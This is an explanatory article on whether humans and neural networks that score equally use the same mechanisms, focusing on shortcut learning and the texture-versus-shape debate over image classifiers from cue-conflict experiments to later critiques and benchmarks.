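# Equal task performance with different mechanisms in humans and neural networks

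## What it means to perform equally and work differently

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values, which engineers set by training the program on examples rather than by writing rules. These networks now match people's scores on many tasks, from naming the object in a photograph to solving abstract puzzles, but equal scores do not show how the networks or the people reached their answers. A system's mechanism is the information it uses on a task and the internal steps that turn that information into an answer. Different mechanisms can produce the same answers, as when a pocket calculator and a schoolchild both work out that 17 times 24 is 408, although the calculator works in binary and the child in tens and units.

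Cognitive scientists have had terms for this distinction for about forty years. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, take them from Pylyshyn, who called two systems weakly equivalent when they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think the strong standard is too demanding for comparing a brain with a computer, and that seems right. Most disputes about networks concern the coarser question of whether the network uses the same properties of the task as people do and combines them in a similar way.

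### The argument from equal success

When a network does as well as people, it is tempting to conclude that it works as people do. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. People and the network face the same task, with the same inputs and the same right answers.
2. Only a few mechanisms do well on a task like this.
3. People and the network both do well.
4. So they probably share a mechanism, or nearly, and what psychologists have found out about people on this task should hold for the network too.

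Convergence is the usual name for the idea in steps 2 and 4, that systems solving the same task under the same constraints end up with similar mechanisms. The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which theorists disagree about and which may well be true of some tasks and false of others.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes what researchers hope to gain if neural networks really do resemble people. They could use a network as a kind of laboratory animal, recording from its artificial neurons in experiments that would be unethical in people, or damaging parts of it to imitate a brain lesion. They could also use knowledge about people to predict how a network will behave. Someone who knew which photographs confuse people could predict which ones will confuse the network, and could trust it with the rest.

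### Training, testing and a cow on a beach

To train an image classifier, engineers collect photographs and label each one. The network takes in the pixel values and outputs a score for every possible label. A training algorithm compares those scores with the correct label, shifts the network's adjustable values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The network can learn to use any property of the picture that lowers the error, because the procedure does not specify which one to use.

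Engineers then measure accuracy on photographs they set aside before training. Usually they split one collection at random, so the held-out photographs come from the same source as the training ones. This in-distribution test shows whether a network has only memorised its examples. An out-of-distribution test uses photographs that differ from the training ones in some systematic way, such as coming from another country or another camera.

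Two rules can score the same on one test and very differently on another. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 1,000 of camels, all on sand. One rule that fits these photographs classifies the animal by its outline. Another answers "cow" if there is grass and "camel" if there isn't. On 200 held-out photographs, half of them of cows, the outline rule fails on six in which a fence hides most of the animal, and the grass rule fails on six others in which drought has turned the pasture yellow, so each scores 97%. On 100 photographs of cows on beaches, the outline rule gets about 97 right, while the grass rule gets none right because it answers "camel" every time.

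An engineer who knew only the 97% score could not tell which rule the network had learned, and a larger held-out set from the same collection would not help much. The grass rule is a shortcut, meaning that it succeeds on in-distribution tests but fails in other cases where the intended rule would still work.

The same problem occurs with photographs of real cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs with the labels that a commercial recognition service gave them. The service labelled a cow on pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two seaside photographs. Three pictures are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures from ten automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from those sites and 41% of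 pictures from nine other sites in the same region with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The background therefore explains some of the errors, but even with most of it removed, the error rate was more than twice as high at the new sites. Differences in lighting or camera may account for some of the remaining gap.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the one a network learns can depend on how it is built as well as on the data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. Shape, size and position therefore all predicted the label, and an in-distribution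 test, which uses pictures arranged the same way, could not show which one the network had learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. People would normally go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. The influence of design is a problem for step 2, because people and networks are built very differently.

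### Performance and competence

The central distinction in Firestone's paper, between competence and performance, comes from Chomsky's work in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability, and performance is what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. The definitions can be narrower for test scores. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) treats performance as observed behaviour, such as accuracy on a benchmark, and competence as the general ability the benchmark was designed to measure.

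Performance can overstate or understate competence. The grass rule performs well but has no competence at recognising cows. Firestone is more interested in the reverse case, and his examples come from the study of infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stared longer at objects that seemed to float without support than at objects resting on a surface. They had the knowledge but lacked the motor control to show it. Sometimes, though, a fairer test confirms that the competence is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim, American Sign Language, and he still failed to acquire its grammar.

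Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a language model's failure always shows a missing competence. Comparisons with people need this caution, because a sceptic who attributes every success to shortcuts and every failure to incapacity will never learn that a network does something well in its own way.

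### Conditions for a fair comparison

Firestone recommends that experimenters put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on the people, and, where neither makes sense, give people and machines different versions of the task.

A standard image classifier makes a single pass through its layers and stops, whereas a person with no deadline can look again and reconsider. Experimenters therefore often flash a picture briefly, so that people must also rely on the fast early stages of vision. The match is never exact, because viewing time has no direct equivalent in a network of this type, as Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) note in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Fatigue has no direct equivalent either, and Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that human testing has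 to allow for it.

Humans and networks also need the same response options. Many classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, so a network may answer "crossword puzzle" because the list doesn't include "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of list for meaningless-looking images that networks had labelled confidently, people agreed with the networks more often than chance. Language models have a similar difficulty with format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a model that could not reply in the form required by a test of reasoning about false beliefs, although the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers may still show that it can do this reasoning.

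Prior experience is harder to equalise, and a network with more of it has already overturned one of Firestone's own examples. He chose judging whether two simple shapes are the same or different as an example of a human–machine difference that would survive a fair test. Kim and colleagues had trained nine networks on such problems, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem, the best network was not significantly above chance even after a million examples. Funke and colleagues then took a larger network already trained on ordinary photographs, gave it 28,000 examples, and got high accuracy on every problem. With only 1,000 examples, the network still found same/different problems harder than problems about spatial arrangement. But adults have had a lifetime of looking at things, so a comparison based on 1,000 examples sets an experienced learner against a nearly fresh one. Funke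 and colleagues changed both the network's size and its earlier training, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The choice of test images can also bias a comparison towards people or machines. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the object. One further crop cut people's recognition rate by 0.71 and that of machine vision systems by only 0.14, so Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lack. But they had used people's responses to choose the crops. When Funke and colleagues used a network's responses instead, the network's recognition rate fell by 0.99. People and the network still needed different crops, so different fragments matter to each, but recognition collapses suddenly in both.

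### Evidence of a different mechanism

Suppose the comparison is fair and the scores match. Researchers have several ways of finding out whether the mechanisms match too.

Researchers can set cues against each other. A cue is any property of the input that helps to predict the right answer. A picture of a cow on a beach creates a cue conflict because the cow's outline points to one label and the background to another. The response shows which cue prevails, but it does not show that the system is unable to use the losing cue, since a network may have had no reason to rely on it during training.

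Researchers can also alter one aspect of the input and see how the answers change. Funke and colleagues did this with the task of deciding whether an image contains a closed outline, which people are thought to solve by following the line all the way round. People were right 88% of the time and a trained network 99.95%. Changing the lines from black to white left people at 91%, but changes of line colour or thickness brought the network down to about chance, although it did well on curved outlines and on outlines with more sides than it had trained on. A second network, which had access only to small patches of the image, still came close to 90%, so the task did not require following the line. The first network did not depend on the patch feature that the second used. The alterations showed that the first network differed from people, but not how it solved the task.

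The same technique works on systems trained to imitate people. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by further training a language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But Richardson and colleagues report that it often still fits the choices when experimenters remove the instructions or make them misleading. Unlike people's choices, Centaur's predictions seem to depend largely on something other than the instructions.

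Patterns of error contain information that a total score leaves out. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call a system human-level if it matches people's accuracy, and human-like if it also resembles them in its mistakes, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers. Suppose a person takes the 200-photograph test from the cow example and fails on six. If her failures were independent of the outline rule's, the two would share 200 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.18 failures on average, so usually none. If they shared five, the same photographs would be hard for both, and a common mechanism would be a reasonable guess. But similar errors can come from different mechanisms. Funke and colleagues mention a network that reproduces a well-known illusion in which a still drawing of coiled snakes seems to rotate. In people the illusion depends on small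 eye movements or blinks, and the network has neither.

People and neural networks can also be compared by how they behave on the way to an answer. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short psychology tasks to 97 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 tasks, the scores of people and agents did not differ significantly. For those tasks, the researchers trained a classifier to tell people from agents. They measured it by the probability that it rates a random human run as more human than a random agent run, which is 0.5 for guessing. The classifier reached 0.55 using task scores alone and 0.88 using measures of how each run unfolded, such as the order of clicks or the tendency to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. Some of that gap may come from the set-up,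 because the agents worked from screenshots and a separate program did their clicking.

Finally, researchers can inspect every value inside a network, which they cannot do with a brain. In a few small cases they have traced the steps from input to answer, but they usually recover a coarser description. The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* describes a study that used about five million human judgments of which of three pictured objects was the odd one out. The researchers collected matching judgments from image networks and extracted the properties that best explained each set of choices. Many of the networks' properties looked human at first. But when the researchers checked one that seemed to mean "animal", they found that it left out many animals and included many things that were not animals.

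A language model's written reasoning and its similarity to brain recordings are both weaker evidence of how it works than they seem. According to Richardson and colleagues, the written reasoning is at best a partial and unreliable record of the computation behind the model's answer. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's high similarity to human brain scans is also found in models of several other designs, including models with no training on the tasks in question.

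## Texture against shape in image classifiers: the cue-conflict experiment

A photograph of a cat contains at least two good cues to its label, the cat's shape and the texture of its fur. These cues agree in ordinary photographs, but Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which they conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People said it was a cat, and the networks labelled it an elephant.

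The "CNNs" in the title are convolutional neural networks. ImageNet is a dataset of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, which was the standard training set for image classifiers at the time.

### The belief that networks recognise shapes

Many researchers had assumed that networks recognise objects mainly by shape. In this view, which Geirhos and colleagues call the shape hypothesis, early layers respond to edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. The hypothesis fitted psychologists' findings that people rely on shape more than on size or texture and easily recognise line drawings.

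Some experiments supported the idea that networks recognise objects by shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, gave three networks drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks named 80–90% of the colour versions correctly. Accuracy dropped by about 15% in greyscale and by a further 30% when only black silhouettes remained. The networks had not been trained on silhouettes, but their accuracy was still far above chance. People were also most accurate on the colour versions and least accurate on the silhouettes. Kubilius and colleagues also used nine invented shapes that could be sorted either by overall proportions or by whether they were spiky, smooth or cube-like. People sort them the second way, and the values in the networks' upper layers grouped them the same way.

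Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed a test from research on how children learn words. They compared an object with one of the same shape and one of the same colour, and checked which of the two was closer to the first in the network's internal values. The network matched by shape in 68% of cases with laboratory pictures and 97% with pictures from the web. Ritter and colleagues called this a shape bias, but they tested shape against colour, not texture.

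Neither study establishes how a network would classify the cat. A network that can identify a silhouette when it has no other cues may still rely on texture in a photograph, and one that gives shape more weight than colour may give texture even more weight.

### Small patches are enough for ImageNet

Work on texture had meanwhile produced an awkward result. Each filter in a convolutional layer yields a map of how strongly it responds at every position in the image. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, multiplied these maps together in pairs and added up the products:

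G(i, j) = Σ F(i, k) × F(j, k), summed over all positions k

Here F(i, k) is the response of filter i at position k. The sum is large when two filters respond in the same places, so the full set of sums records which features occur together but not where they occur. Gatys and colleagues used these sums to describe texture. They then trained a simple classifier to name objects from the sums alone, taken from the last convolutional stage of the VGG-19 network. The correct label was among the classifier's five highest-scoring answers (top-5 accuracy) for 87.7% of ImageNet test pictures, against 88.6% for the whole network.

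That does not yet rule out shape, because filters late in a network respond to large regions of the image, and much of an object's form could survive inside a single region. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, removed this possibility with networks they named BagNets. A BagNet divides the image into small square patches and scores each patch separately for all 1,000 labels. It then averages the scores over all patches and picks the label with the highest average. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so the network cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts.

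A BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy with patches of 33 by 33 pixels from pictures of 224 by 224. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the picture's area, it reached 80.5%, as good as AlexNet, the network that started the boom in deep learning for vision. For the tench, a large fish, the most influential patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for a handheld computer.

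BagNets show that local patches can be enough to classify images, but not that other networks use them. Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks do by scrambling pictures with the texture method of Gatys and colleagues, which keeps local patterns and destroys the layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. Brendel and Bethge also covered parts of a picture one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of covering well-separated parts add up, and in VGG-16 they nearly did when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper networks such as ResNet-50, distant parts influenced each other more, so local patches explain those networks' decisions less well.

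### Building and running the conflict test

The Tübingen group's interest in texture grew out of its work on noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber (2018) found that networks trained on one type of image distortion beat people on that type but did very badly on others. Geirhos explains in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that a little noise quickly ruins the fine structure of a picture, while the outline of the object survives a great deal of it. A classifier that depended on fine structure would therefore be fragile in this way.

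Geirhos and colleagues defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette. They defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur or skin. Under this definition, many bottles together count as a texture, but a single bottle does not.

They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle, clock and truck, and 48 texture images, three per category. They kept only images that four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) all classified correctly. People also classified nearly all of them correctly, so humans and networks performed almost equally on the unaltered images.

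The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings of the same objects. But a drawing differs from a photograph in many ways at once, and networks often fail on any unfamiliar kind of image. The researchers therefore wanted pictures that looked broadly like photographs but had conflicting texture and shape.

The experiment used cue-conflict images made by style transfer, which Gatys and colleagues had developed from their texture method. A program adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network's upper layers respond to it much as they do to an object photograph, and the correlations between the network's features match those for a texture image. The result has the contours of the photograph and the surface of the texture image. Five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of object and texture gave 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, both cues came from the same category,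 so the analysis used the other 1,200.

Ten people judged the conflict pictures. In each trial they saw a small square to look at, then the picture for 300 ms (the paper's appendix gives 200 ms), then a patch of noise for 200 ms. The noise was meant to limit people, as far as possible, to a single pass of visual processing, like that of the networks. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture, and the researchers told people that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks received the same pictures, and the researchers mapped their 1,000 ImageNet labels to the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

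When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Three other networks, including a much deeper one, gave similar results, as did one trained on Open Images, a different large collection of photographs.

Different instructions hardly changed people's answers. Ten other participants, told to ignore texture, answered almost exactly like the first group. Another ten were told to ignore shape and name the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), this group named the texture correctly on 14.2% of pictures, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing.

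The size of the networks' texture bias depends on how the pictures are made. When Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture, people still followed shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, independently made 40 pictures of that kind. VGG-19 gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label in 23 of them. The shape label was more probable in 14 of the 20 pictures of manufactured objects but in only 3 of the 20 pictures of animals. The network did poorly on these pictures overall, and its first choice matched one of the two cues in just nine of the 40.

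Baker and colleagues also found that the shape information in these networks is mostly local. When they rearranged silhouettes in a way that kept small stretches of contour but destroyed the overall form, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they instead made small changes along the contour, people still recognized the objects easily but the networks failed.

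Later researchers have disputed how well style transfer separates texture from shape. Some much larger models classify by shape far more often than these four networks, which date from 2012 to 2015.

### Calculating shape bias

The percentages above are values of a measure called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Hermann and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 and published its raw figures. On the conflict pictures, 11.7% of its answers matched the shape and 48.4% matched the texture. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%, close to the 22.1% for the ResNet-50 in the original study. A shape bias above 50% means that a classifier's answers match the shape more often than the texture.

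The remaining 39.9% of its answers matched neither cue, and the formula leaves them out. Shape bias therefore does not measure how well a network recognises shapes, and it can rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures. Hermann and colleagues' results for AlexNet include an example. After ordinary training, 17.5% of its answers matched shape and 41.2% matched texture, a bias of 29.8%. After training instead to work out how far a picture had been rotated, 21.6% matched shape and 24.3% matched texture, a bias of 47.0%. Most of the rise came from the 17-point fall in texture answers, as shape answers increased by only about four points.

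### Retraining on Stylized-ImageNet

The low shape bias could come from the design of convolutional networks or from the photographs they train on. To separate the two, Geirhos and colleagues kept the design and changed the photographs. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept its label. The new texture does not help identify the object, but the object's contours mostly survive. They made this data set, Stylized-ImageNet, with a different, faster style-transfer method than the one used for the cue-conflict pictures, so that a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by learning the quirks of one method.

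BagNets made it possible to check that local patches were no longer enough to classify the images. The table shows top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same dataset. The BagNet scores on ordinary ImageNet are slightly below those Brendel and Bethge reported.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (whole picture) | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
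| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Restricting a network to 9-pixel patches lowers its accuracy by 23 percentage points on ordinary photographs and by 69 on the repainted ones in Stylized-ImageNet. To do well on the repainted images, a network has to combine information from distant parts of the picture.

Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, and in many of the 16 categories the bias was almost as high as people's. The retrained network also reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs without further training, while the standard ResNet-50 reached only 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet. This comparison somewhat favors the retrained network, because the researchers started its training from the weights of a network already trained on ImageNet.

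They also trained on both collections together, with or without a final round on ImageNet alone. The next table compares the four versions of ResNet-50. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first answer. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds and outlines objects in a scene. The corruption error averages over 15 types of damage to the picture, such as noise, blur, snow and compression.

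| Training pictures | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues argue that relying on shape makes a network more robust, because rain or noise disturbs an object's surface more easily than its outline. One experiment supports this well. They tested networks on the distortions from their earlier study, and the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet beat the standard one in almost every case and came close to human performance, although it had not been trained on any of those distortions. Training on one distortion at a time had failed to produce such general robustness.

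The results on the 15 corruptions in the table fit the argument less well. The network with the 81% shape bias did better than the standard one on noise but worse on blur and compression, and its average was no better. Training on both collections brought a clear improvement, but it also doubled the number of pictures and made them much more varied, so some of the gain may come from that variety and not from shape.

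### The same design with different solutions

ResNet-50 came to rely on either texture or shape depending on its training images, so its architecture doesn't force a network to rely on texture. Hermann and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on cue-conflict images, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. Their cleanest test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because naming the large letter is then as solvable as naming the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to do it.

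They also raised shape bias without using any paintings. Engineers usually train networks on random crops of each photograph, some as small as 8% of it. These crops often cut through the object's outline but keep plenty of texture. Cropping from the centre instead raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops, combined with colour changes, blur, noise and longer training, raised it to 62.2%, though ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Changing the network's design had less effect. CORnet-S, a network built to resemble the primate visual system, had a shape bias of 20.3%.

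A network that classifies by texture may still contain much information about shape. When Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the values in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it identified the shape in 77.9% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%. With ResNet-50, the classifier identified texture more often than shape, but it still identified the shape in 66.2% of the pictures. Much of this shape information was lost in the networks' final stages, which produce the label. The texture bias therefore depends partly on which information the last layers use.

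A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs reveals little about its shape bias. Three of Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and two with mild changes of colour or blur, scored 76.6%, 76.9% and 76.8% on ImageNet, but their shape biases were 19.5%, 25.8% and 30.7%. Earlier, Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. The copies reached almost identical accuracy, but their preference for shape over colour varied, and this variation was not significantly related to accuracy.

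This result counts against the claim that only a few mechanisms do well on a given task. At least two work on ImageNet, and one of them, adding up evidence from small patches, is very different from what people do. The two did not do equally well, since ResNet-50 lost 16 points of ImageNet accuracy when it was trained only on repainted pictures. Texture is a sensible cue for a network whose only task is to label ImageNet photographs.

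The argument from equal success also assumes that people and networks face the same task, which is doubtful here. Both were tested on the same 160 photographs, but they had learned about objects differently. People learn by walking round objects, handling them and seeing them in different light, and under those conditions a cat's shape is a much more reliable guide to what it is than its fur.

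## Whether the texture bias was measured correctly, and what later models show

The evidence that image classifiers prefer texture comes mainly from the cue-conflict pictures of Geirhos and colleagues. In 2025 and 2026, several groups argued that the pictures, the way people gave their answers and the shape-bias formula had all distorted the comparison between people and networks. One reply was that the difference is real and comes from the way convolutional networks are built. Part of the disagreement is about how much of an object a network must use for its behaviour to count as recognising shape.

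### Objections to the cue-conflict pictures

Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so a cat with elephant skin also has elephant skin all around it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this favours texture, because a convolutional network adds up evidence from every position in the image. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this on 86 networks by removing the texture from the background. Shape bias rose substantially across the networks, although the objects' shapes had not changed, so part of the measured texture bias was a response to the background. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the rise from training on stylised images.

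The texture images also contain some shape. When a program paints a boat with the texture of a chair, it can copy pieces of the chair's contour. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, looked for this by comparing networks' accuracy on the cue-conflict pictures, category by category, with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy at identifying the shape in the conflict pictures correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that the "shape" in these pictures is mostly local contour. Accuracy at identifying the texture also correlated with accuracy on the shape drawings, as one would expect if the textures contained some shape.

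Kim and colleagues then asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a sample of pictures, and measured how well they agreed with one another on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For the cue-conflict pictures, agreement was 0.73 on shape and only 0.29 on texture. This casts doubt on an earlier result from Geirhos and colleagues, whose participants were right on only 14.2% of the pictures when told to name the texture. Some of them may have been unable to tell what the texture was, rather than strongly drawn to the shape. Networks identified the texture more often, so people and networks differ here in what they can recognise as well as in which cue they tend to use.

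Participants in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking on icons. Burgert and colleagues point out that the icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged undecided participants towards shape. This effect is probably small, because a participant shown a cat with elephant skin could click on either a cat or an elephant, and both icons were silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but it had no cue-conflict pictures, so it cannot show how much the icons mattered.

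Kim and colleagues show that the shape-bias formula ignores how often a network recognises either cue. They compare a network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% with another that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often.

Kim and colleagues also object to restricting networks to the benchmark's own categories. A network whose first choice is "rabbit" and second choice is "cat" is counted as recognising a cat if "rabbit" is not on the list. With the restriction, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in 20% of the cue-conflict pictures on average and the texture in 30%. Without it, they named the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%. These averages correspond to a shape bias of 40% with the restriction and 16% without it, so the restriction in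 the 2018 method made networks look more like people. The restriction is also well justified, because the people had only 16 options too.

### Taking one cue away at a time

A network may follow the more conspicuous cue in an unusual picture but depend on the other cue in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy.

They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Twenty people saw each photograph for 200 ms, either unaltered or altered in one of four ways. The researchers disrupted global shape by cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine surface detail and mostly spares edges, and removed colour by converting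 the picture to greyscale. The networks classified the same pictures.

The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the unaltered ones. Accuracy on the unaltered pictures was between 93% and 97% for every entry in the table. The standard ResNet-50 had only basic training, while the modern one had the same design but longer and more varied training. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and processes each one using information from any of the others. CLIP is a ViT that was trained to match pictures with their captions.

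| | Texture weakened | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| ViT | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept four-fifths of its accuracy when a filter weakened texture, but about a quarter when images were cut into small tiles and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test made this look like a preference for texture.

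Comparing columns is less reliable than it looks because the treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling small tiles left only 18% of the shape signal. A network could depend heavily on texture and still do fairly well with half of it. The researchers acknowledge that their alterations reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between tiles. Comparing rows within one column is safer because every system was tested on the same pictures. Even then, the newer networks may have an advantage, because some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble shuffling.

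Cutting a picture into nine shuffled tiles lowered people's accuracy by less than 4%, a surprisingly small drop if people recognise objects by their overall shape. But a tile a third of the picture wide often contains a whole head or wheel, and the photographs still had their colours and textures. People may prefer shape when cues conflict and still be able to recognise objects from whatever cues remain. The suppression test measures this ability, so it cannot overturn the finding that people follow shape when cues conflict.

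The cue a network relies on also depends on the images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on other kinds of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs lost much of their accuracy when texture was weakened, as one might expect, since the categories include fields and residential areas. For most of the medical image datasets, removing colour reduced accuracy the most.

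### Testing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict pictures with REFINED-BIAS, a collection in which each picture shows only one cue. It contains ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 pictures of each. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

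The new score uses the network's full ranking of its 1,000 labels. Each picture scores 1 divided by the rank of its correct label, so a picture whose correct label comes second scores 1/2. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture pictures. Kim and colleagues then calculate shape preference by putting these two averages into the shape-bias formula in place of the counts of answers.

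Reporting sensitivity to shape and texture separately distinguishes a network that recognises both cues well from one that recognises both badly. With this method, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures.

The clearest evidence for the new measure, REFINED-BIAS, comes from networks that Kim and colleagues deliberately degraded. They reduced the precision of the values stored in ResNets from 32 bits down to 2, and ImageNet accuracy fell. As the networks got worse, their shape preference on the cue-conflict pictures rose, while their sensitivity to both shape and texture on REFINED-BIAS declined. Coarser values presumably don't make a network more human-like, so the rise in shape preference is best explained by the loss of texture answers.

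Other parts of the validation are weaker. Kim and colleagues classified training methods in advance by whether they should increase shape preference, then counted agreement with the results as support for their benchmark. This assumes the answers to some of the questions the benchmark is meant to test. Their group of networks trained on pictures with misleading textures had only three members, so the lack of a significant effect on the cue-conflict pictures is not very informative. And since the shape pictures and the texture pictures come from different categories, the new preference score compares how well a network recognises clocks with how well it recognises strawberries. It doesn't show which cue the network would follow if a clock had the surface of a strawberry.

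In studies that relate shape bias to accuracy, networks of one design with different training are more accurate on ImageNet when they prefer texture more, while networks of different designs with similar training are more accurate when they prefer shape more. These patterns are compatible, although Kim and colleagues also see a contradiction here. Hermann and colleagues had found both in a single study. Blurring the training pictures or adding noise to them makes texture less useful and lowers accuracy somewhat, while a better design can improve both accuracy and the use of shape.

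### Network design or training

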